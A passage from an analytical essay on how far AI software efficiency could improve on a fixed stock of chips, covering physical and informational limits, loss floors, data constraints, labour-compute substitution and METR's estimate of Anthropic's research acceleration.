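Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. If an Opus 4 model has 450 billion active parameters, as Nesov guesses, it needs 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, ignoring the extra computation for long texts. At 10 tokens a second, which is faster than people speak, it needs 9 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is about a hundredth of the middle figure for the brain, and slightly less than the lowest figure in Carlsmith's plausible range. At 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the example stock could run 4.4 million copies of the model, but would match only 40,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

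So a current model already uses less compute to run than a brain, although it takes more to train. If its training took 10²⁶ FLOP, the same compute could run it at human speed for about 350,000 years, whereas a person learns for 30. Training is therefore equivalent to using about a hundredth of the brain's FLOP/s for about 11,000 times as long, which gives the hundredfold gap in the first row of the table. The model's weakness is that it needs so much training material. The brain has some 200 times as many connections as the model has active parameters, but learns from far less experience.

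This comparison measures speed rather than useful work, and a model may write thousands of tokens about a problem that a person solves at a glance. If it needs a hundred times as many tokens as a person for the same job, its advantage over a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s disappears. The comparison also depends on an outsider's guess about the model's size, but even a model ten times as large would need less than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

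Inference may still have plenty of headroom. Better software has recently cut its cost about threefold a year, and this could continue even though inference already uses less compute than a brain, because the brain isn't a lower limit. But the comparison with the brain can't show that inference has several more orders of magnitude to go. Forethought expected gains other than training efficiency to raise its total somewhat, and any such increase would need other evidence.

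### Much lower and much higher estimates

In a later paper, Forethought estimates 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 11. The estimate starts from the point when AI can fully automate AI research, so any earlier progress is additional.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom the paper cites, expect far less. They doubt that AI systems improving their own software could sustain an explosion for more than one order of magnitude. They are forecasting how long fast progress would last, and it could stall long before reaching a limit. Past progress is also a reason for caution. According to Forethought, Epoch AI found that the efficiency of reaching GPT-2's level improved by two orders of magnitude in three years, and did not find a much larger gain over any period. Ten orders of magnitude would take five such improvements in a row. However, that evidence is about reaching an old level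 of ability with less compute, where the limit is probably closer.

The estimate could also be far too low. Without the cut from 14 orders of magnitude to 10, Forethought's range would be 6 to 20. The guess of 3 to 30 for a better learning algorithm has no derivation, and known physical limits, such as Landauer's limit on the minimum energy needed to erase information, don't rule out 3,000. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limits "a massive remaining uncertainty".

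Gains on this scale have a precedent in hardware, where the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. But chipmakers took 36 years and kept building new factories, whereas a developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to make all its gains on the same machines.

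## Physical and informational limits on a fixed machine

A developer with a fixed stock of chips is limited mainly by things like the chips' memory and the number formats they support, whatever software it runs. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and information theory shows that a model's loss cannot fall below a certain minimum, but neither restricts the developer much. Researchers know some of these limits far more exactly than they know the brain's FLOP count.

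### Landauer's limit

A computer gives off heat whenever it discards information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from it. By Landauer's principle, each bit lost releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

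Forethought converts this into FLOP. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Current chips achieve about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude less. A machine at the limit could deliver the example stock's 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s using just over a watt.

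A developer can't get these efficiency gains from chips it already owns, because the energy per operation depends on the transistors, wires and voltages inside them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that conventional chip technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as it was then, but that would require new chips. Reversible computing could go below Landauer's limit by never erasing bits, but would need an even more thorough redesign. Forethought therefore counts the 6.5 orders of magnitude as progress in chip technology, separate from its twelve orders of magnitude for software.

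Software can still save energy by moving less data. Fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, over 30 times as much as a 16-bit operation. But a developer that can already power all its chips gains little from a lower electricity bill and more from the time it saves.

### Speed, memory and number formats

A chip has a peak speed, a fixed amount of memory, and a fixed bandwidth, which is the rate at which it can move data between memory and processor. Utilisation falls when the processor has to wait for data.

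A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that can read 4 × 10¹² bytes a second must perform 250 operations on every byte it reads to run at full speed. Generating a single answer takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so at one byte per parameter it uses only 0.8% of the chip's speed. If the chip works on 125 answers at once, it can use each parameter for all of them after reading it once, and it reaches full speed. Good software groups answers this way, but each answer also needs its own memory, so the chip's memory capacity limits how many it can process together.

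The example developer runs at 40% utilisation, so it could improve by at most 2.5 times, but many developers run at lower utilisation and have more to gain. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training jobs on a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% considered healthy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a recent pretraining run, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At 20%, the maximum improvement is a factor of 5. No developer achieves this, partly because chips multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill the gaps at the edges with zeros. Developers may also overestimate their utilisation. The reported figure for one of Nvidia's jobs was 54%, but the chips' own counters showed 26%.

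Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, provided that the chip has circuits for the smaller format. Nvidia's chips gained 16-bit BF16 with the Ampere generation, 8-bit formats with Ada and Hopper, and a 4-bit format with Blackwell. A developer with Hopper chips can store parameters in 4 bits to save memory, but the chips can't multiply them any faster than 8-bit numbers.

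On Blackwell chips, going from 16 bits to 4 should ideally make training four times as fast. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, got just over twice the speed at best on a model with 8 billion parameters, partly because the chips also have to rescale and repack the numbers. A version that ran almost as fast ended with a training loss 2.11% higher than in 16-bit training. On the Chinchilla fit, a 2.11% rise from a loss of 2.00 is equivalent to dividing training compute by 2.3, which would cancel the whole speed-up. From a loss of 2.30, it is equivalent to dividing compute by 1.7.

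Nvidia had better results with a larger run. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit precision had nearly the same loss as one trained in 8-bit, though a small gap appeared late in training.

A developer that trains in 16-bit at 40% utilisation could therefore gain at most a factor of 10 from raising utilisation and lowering precision together, or a factor of 5 if its chips don't support precision below 8 bits. If it already trains in 8-bit, these limits are halved.

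### Why loss has a floor

Suppose that after a certain phrase, people write "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61. This is the entropy of the next word. A model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 0.69, and the extra 0.08 is the model's own error. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, state the general rule:

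cross-entropy loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model has every probability right. The entropy is therefore the irreducible loss, E.

Nobody can measure the entropy directly, because most passages occur only once, and a single continuation doesn't show what else the writer might have written. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the text alone isn't enough to determine how much of a model's loss is entropy and how much is error. Researchers instead estimate the entropy by extrapolating from the losses of models of several sizes. For web text from August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate a floor of 0.317 nats per byte (nats are the units of a loss calculated with natural logarithms), with a range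 of 0.260 to 0.334. The top of that range is the lowest loss they measured. The best model could therefore reduce its loss by another 0.017 nats per byte if the floor is 0.317, or by more than four times as much if it is 0.260.

The floor on a model's loss differs between kinds of text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fitted curves to the fall in one small model's loss as it is given more of the preceding text. The curves level off at 2.20 nats per token for Wikipedia, 2.40 for general web text and 3.28 for poetry. The floor for OpenAI's code can't be inferred from these figures.

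The floor also depends on how much context the model has. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that loss on web text was still falling after 10,000 characters of context. Other documents can lower the floor further. Nobody can predict the time of a meeting from the first half of an email, but a model that is also given the sender's calendar might. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a part that extra context can remove and a part that it can't.

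None of this caps effective compute. Under a power law, the loss approaches the floor without reaching it. With an exponent of 0.15, even twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute would leave 1.6% of the present reducible loss.

A model whose loss is near the floor can still become much more useful, because most tokens are routine and the rare ones that matter barely affect the average loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 decides whether a mathematical argument works, and that a better model has a 61% probability of getting such a token right, up from 5%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00025.

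Text can also have low entropy and still be extremely hard to predict. If a page gives a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors, the factors add no entropy, because the number determines them. But a model would have to factor the number to predict them, while the writer could have started with the two primes and multiplied them. The true floor may therefore be lower than any program on the developer's chips could reach, and a model that got close to it would have abilities that the writers lacked.

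### How much a parameter can hold

Memory limits the number of parameters, and each parameter can store a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this amount by training models on invented biographies. They chose each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information the facts contained. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Compressing the trained models to 8 bits per parameter didn't reduce the amount stored, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Since an 8-bit parameter can't hold more than 8 bits, better software could at most quadruple the 2 bits per parameter measured here.

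Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits increased capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter with a different set-up, so the figure is clearly not universal.

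Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters storing 2 bits each could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. A trillion parameters could hold about 140 times as much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much more pessimistic estimate, that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, takes about a trillion parameters. Even then, a developer could keep rare facts in files and let the model look them up.

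Skill is different from stored facts. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that text. In their experiments, models memorised training data until they reached capacity, then began to replace particular details with general patterns, which take up less room.

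Poor training can also leave a model far short of its capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk text with one part of useful text, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they would have without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text raised this to half, a tenfold gain on the same chips and with the same number of parameters.

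### Learning more from the same text

A developer could run out of text before it runs out of better algorithms. On the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the hundred-day run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP should train about 1.7 trillion parameters on 34 trillion tokens. If a new method cut the compute needed for each training step by a factor of 100, the developer would do best to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text, or 340 trillion tokens. But the supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, the supply would take 78 years to grow tenfold.

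The developer would therefore need ways to learn more from each token. Kim and colleagues looked for them by training on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. Ordinary training, with repeated passes and larger models, reduced the loss to 3.75 before the models began to overfit, learning the quirks of the training text and getting worse on new text. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, lowered the best achievable loss to an estimated 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered it to 3.17. Ordinary training would have needed about five times as much text to match that.

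The 3.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best group they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, performed as if it had 3.75 times as much text. If each model made about 16 passes over the text, as their settings imply, the group took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 11,000 times what a single Chinchilla-style pass over the same text would take. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can't increase the compute for its main training run by that much.

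A developer could use extra computation to get more from small amounts of valuable text. When Kim and colleagues gave an existing model further training in mathematics, a group of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion. They also trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage, so the extra computation need not carry over to inference.

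Later work has gotten more out of limited data. In the Slowrun, a contest with 100 million tokens and no limit on compute, the starting point used by *q0* (2026) already matched a reference model trained on a billion tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated training works better when the model updates its parameters after smaller batches of text. But smaller batches give a developer's 100,000 chips less to do in parallel, so training may take longer even if the total FLOP stay the same. Without such techniques, the benefit of repetition runs out sooner. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 result that up to four passes over a text are nearly as good as fresh text, but the benefit of further passes falls quickly.

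### Facts that only experiments can supply

Some facts aren't in any text, so no learning method can extract them. If existing papers don't settle whether a new compound is toxic, a model can't deduce the answer from them, and someone has to test the compound.

AI research depends on such facts too, but a developer can find most of them on its own chips. If nobody knows whether a training method still works at 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer can run it at that scale to find out. The experiment uses compute, but it does not require a laboratory or years of waiting for patients to recover.

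Expert knowledge is harder to replace. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that much recent progress came from collecting better examples of what skilled people already do. Once models surpass those people, they have to produce their own examples, by thinking for longer or by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. New inventions are also hard for models to learn because little has been written about them. Models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts and programs about it, but a method invented last week may be described in only a handful of documents.

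Forethought expects these problems to slow AI research on fixed chips by less than a factor of two. This estimate is a judgement, and it relies on AI researchers finding ways to learn from far fewer examples. For other jobs, Forethought suggests recording people at work. A thousand people recorded for four months would supply more than 300 years of experience. This approach seems plausible for office work, but much less so for work where the outcome of a decision takes years to appear.

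### Finitely many programs

A given set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so there must be a best possible one, and software can't improve forever. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this point in a footnote to Forethought's report on whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion.

If each of the 100,000 chips in the example has 200 gigabytes of memory, the stock can hold 1.6 × 10¹⁷ bits, and the number of ways to fill that memory has about 48 quadrillion digits. Nobody could find the best program by trying every possible one, because there are about 10²⁴⁰ programs just 100 bytes long, and the whole stock would perform only about 10³⁶ operations in a billion years. The count also doesn't show how much better than today's programs the best one would be. Eth and Davidson suspect that the best program would be far better than a human researcher,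 since people were just the first animals clever enough to do science.

Signals also take time to cross the hardware. At the 1.83 GHz clock speed of an Nvidia H100, light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle, so a signal needs at least 600 cycles to cross a 100-metre hall. This limits how quickly the stock of chips can carry out a long chain of steps that each depend on the last, but not how good a result the chain could produce.

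### An exact bound for one operation

Multiplying matrices takes up most of the computation in training and running a model. The textbook method needs n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and many researchers came to expect that the exponent could fall to 2. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it can't, and formalised the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) summarises the main theorem, which is that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so very large matrices take at least about n^2.25 operations. In October, OpenAI had published a method that achieves this exponent, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets it out step by step.

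The theorem also gives a minimum for every size, n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, the minimum is 500 million, while the textbook method uses a trillion. A method whose work grows as n^2.25 could still be slower than the textbook method at this size, because the exponent leaves out any constant factor. The gap therefore doesn't show that software could make training 2,000 times faster. If, for illustration, a method took a million times n^2.25 operations, it would beat the textbook method only when n exceeded 100 million. At one byte per entry, two matrices of that size and their product would fill 30 petabytes, more than the 20 petabytes of memory in the entire example stock.

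Even modest savings are hard to achieve on existing chips. Fast methods replace some multiplications with additions, but Nvidia's chips have special circuits for multiplying small blocks of numbers in the textbook way. By Pedersen and colleagues' figures, these circuits on an H100 perform 16 times as many operations per cycle as the general-purpose circuits, which would have to do most of the extra additions.

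Most importantly, the bound applies only to computing the exact product of two arbitrary matrices. A developer can build a better model without computing the same products as before. It can train on better text, or use a design that reaches the same loss with fewer or smaller matrices. A mixture-of-experts model skips the multiplications for most of its parameters on each token, and the theorem doesn't limit how many multiplications a developer can save this way.

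## Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

How fast a developer with fixed chips could approach these limits depends on its research, which needs both labour and experiment compute. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and the chips run the tests that show which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that neither input is much use without the other.

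AI can add labour without any new chips, by speeding up the staff and eventually by replacing them, but it can't add FLOP for experiments in the same way. Progress on fixed chips therefore depends on how well extra labour can make up for experiments the developer can't run.

### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company minimising the cost of a given amount of research will use σ% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

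The usual equation assumes that σ is constant:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute and L is labour, each as a multiple of its present amount. F is the resulting speed of software progress, as a multiple of the present speed, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labour.

When σ is 1, the equation becomes the product K^γ × L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb-Douglas form. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a version in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour on the same chips then gives about 3.5 times the progress (10^0.55). Each further tenfold increase in labour multiplies progress by about 3.5 again, with no upper limit.

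An elasticity of 0.5 gives a very different result. With equal weights and compute fixed at 1, the equation reduces to

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L)

Ten times the labour now gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the progress. Unlimited labour would remove only the 0.05, so progress could at most double.

| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 (Greenblatt's exponents) | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
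| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 45 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

The other columns use equal weights. At σ = 0.8, labour and compute are still complements, but the ceiling is 16, so research could speed up a great deal before the shortage of experiments stopped it. Evidence that the two are complements is therefore little help in working out how much research could speed up without a reasonably precise value for σ.

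Labour here depends on how fast researchers work as well as how many there are. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a "serial labour acceleration" of 4 as AI help worth as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Ten researchers usually achieve less than one researcher working at ten times the speed, because they have to coordinate and some of their work overlaps. A developer that runs ten times as many automated researchers should therefore use a value below 10 for L.

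### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 will use 3.2 times as much of it per employee, while one with an elasticity of 2.58 will use about 380 times as much.

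The first specification gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. As the price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages, the companies shifted their spending towards compute.

The second specification replaces FLOP with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

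The two specifications differ on whether experiments must grow with the leading models. If a test on a small model of fixed size stays as informative as before, experiments get cheaper whenever chips do. But suppose each test must be a tenth the size of the latest training run, and training runs grow a hundredfold while chips become ten times cheaper. Each test then costs ten times as much as before. Under this second specification, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that staff were a poor substitute for experiments.

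The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because a fixed ratio assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The fixed ratio also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data (an R² of 0.98) is no reason to trust it. Only the response of headcount to prices is left to determine σ.

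The first estimate has a similar weakness. Training runs grew for many reasons besides cheaper chips, including a large increase in investment, and the estimate can wrongly count that growth as substitution. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed, and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the leading training runs.

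A developer with fixed chips would at least stop enlarging its training runs, so the compute needed for each experiment would stop rising. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to repeat last year's test, but they would not let the developer run more near-frontier experiments, as Whitfill and Wu note. Its next model would use the better algorithms too, along with the full training budget, so a test at a tenth of that model's size would take as many FLOP as before.

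With the same labour and a tenth of the experiment compute, a company would progress 35% as fast on Greenblatt's exponents and 18% as fast in the example with an elasticity of 0.5. Some companies do have far less compute than their rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. But the progress of smaller companies is a poor test of these figures, because they can copy published methods and distil from their rivals' models instead of discovering everything by themselves.

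### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

More recent evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026 and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

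METR measured capability with Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

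METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, so most of the gain presumably came from people working with AI.

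*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That forecast is for a company that can still buy chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so the forecast is also hard to check.

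Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Both organisations relied on Anthropic's internal data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

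Taken alone, the scores of released models could reflect a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well. If that fit is right, some of the year's progress was a one-time gain, and the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's central figure.

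### From a doubling to ten times the labour

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the researchers' speedup. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see its unredacted version.

Effective compute grows through both better software and larger training runs. Suppose that software used to add 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and training compute 0.4. If training compute still adds 0.4, doubling the total from 1.0 to 2.0 requires software to add 1.6, or about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

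Labour is also only one input to software progress. In a Cobb-Douglas equation with equal exponents, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. With Greenblatt's exponents, it takes 3.5 to 7.4 times the labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If research effort had to double every year to sustain the old pace, it would have to quadruple every year to sustain a pace twice as fast. The number of human researchers is growing about as fast as it used to, so the extra effort has to come from AI. Cotra guesses that, after several months of faster progress, AI must now be multiplying labour by about 10.

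Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12, a striking match, but people judge their own productivity badly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, because of its small sample and its framing, and because it is known to be hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

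An estimate based on Anthropic's code is much lower. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only coding. In a Cobb-Douglas equation for coding and other work, eight times the code then makes a researcher about 2.8 times (8^0.5) as productive.

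Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI tends to write longer code and makes it easy to produce code that hardly matters. With Greenblatt's exponents, 2.5 times the labour makes software progress 1.7 times as fast. If software supplied 60% of the earlier growth, as in the example above, overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast.

The estimates of 2.5 and 10 are for different periods, and AI may help researchers with more than coding, but a fourfold rise in less than half a year would be remarkable. A small randomised trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), suggests a smaller change from one model to a later one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The trial used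 only one task, in which people can test their changes quickly.

Cotra's calculation also tests the elasticity. If σ were 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of labour could make software progress 2.5 times as fast on the same experiment compute. So either labour replaces experiments better than that, or AI was not the main cause of the speed-up, or Anthropic ran many more experiments.

### Did Anthropic also add experiments?

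Tadepalli thinks extra research compute contributed to the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for research is a separate budget. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them K times the compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, progress is then multiplied by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. AI's direct contribution is 55% of this on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI directly and 36% to extra research compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

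Some of METR's interviews support this account. Anthropic researchers described trying many more ideas at once, and one said the bottleneck was now ideas and compute rather than code.

Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same, but Anthropic would have had to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost rose steeply, the company would have added less research compute, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. By Tadepalli's calculation, that share would return to 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. The weakest part of the argument is that it infers what Anthropic did from what a sensible company would do. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing its research compute for the past two years.

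If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's figure for labour is too high. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast would take only 2 to 3 times the labour, along with 2 to 3 times the experiment compute, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is much closer to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 than to the staff's estimate of 12.

With 2.5 times the labour and no extra experiment compute, software progress would be 1.7 times as fast, rather than 2.5 times. A developer whose stock of chips has stopped growing would also lose the ordinary growth in compute that supported the old pace. Kwa puts that growth at threefold a year, which multiplies research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. To replace it with labour alone, the developer would need an extra 2.5-fold increase in labour every year. Even Cotra's tenfold gain in labour would cover only about two and a half years without new chips.

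Those figures assume an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, tripling both inputs would triple the speed of progress, but no amount of extra labour could triple it without more chips.

nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic sped up by adopting reasoning training a year after OpenAI, doubts that AI labour had much to do with it. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of OpenAI's in 2024, the leading models should by now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and then progressed at a roughly steady rate. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's either.

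In that case, METR's doubling can't be used to work out how much AI has sped up researchers, and Cotra's calculation no longer has a valid starting point. A developer that has a fixed supply of chips and already trains its models to reason could not expect another gain of this kind.

METR's account is compatible with part of this, since METR accepts that other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. But METR attributes most of the continuing acceleration to AI, for reasons that Anthropic redacted. More data should help to separate the two explanations. If AI assistance is compounding, Anthropic's scores should rise faster and faster, whereas after a single change in training they should rise at a new but steady rate. One year of scores is too little to tell which is happening, particularly as the benchmarks are close to their maximum scores.

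### Getting more from each experiment

Extra labour can replace compute only by making experiments more useful or less expensive. Suppose that one idea in 20 works, and that testing an idea takes one unit of compute. A developer then spends 20 units for each success. Researchers with more time could reduce this in several ways:

- Fewer bugs. If bugs ruin a quarter of all tests, eliminating them yields a third more usable results from the same chips.
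- Stopping early. If researchers can recognise a failing idea after a tenth of its test, the 19 failures cost 1.9 units and the success costs 1, for a total of 2.9 units instead of 20.
- Better choice. If careful reading and analysis raise the success rate to one in ten, the cost of a success halves to 10 units.

The savings overlap, so multiplying them overstates the total. With a success rate of one in ten, stopping early reduces the compute needed to 1.9 units, so the two methods together save a factor of 10.5, while multiplying their separate savings would give almost 14. Each saving also has a limit, which a developer would reach by eliminating every bug or choosing perfectly. Forecasters shouldn't add these savings to an estimate of σ, because it already includes the ways researchers ordinarily save compute.

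Smaller tests could save much more. Whitfill and Wu allow for them in their second specification with a factor x, which is 1,000 if tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable. A constant x doesn't affect their estimate of σ. But if AI became better than people at predicting large runs from small ones, x would rise, which would have the same effect as adding chips for experiments. Data from 2014 to 2024 can't show how likely that is.

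Developers already put a lot of work into such predictions. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, led by Ted Moskovitz, which tries to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a large run.

A sensible developer would test in stages. Testing a thousand ideas at a thousandth of full scale takes as much compute as one full training run. Testing the best 50 at a hundredth adds half a run, and testing the best three at a tenth adds 0.3 of a run, for a total of 1.8 runs. Testing all thousand at a tenth would take as much compute as 100 full runs. But the first stage would discard some of the most valuable ideas, because improvements that help only in larger training runs can look useless at a thousandth of the scale.

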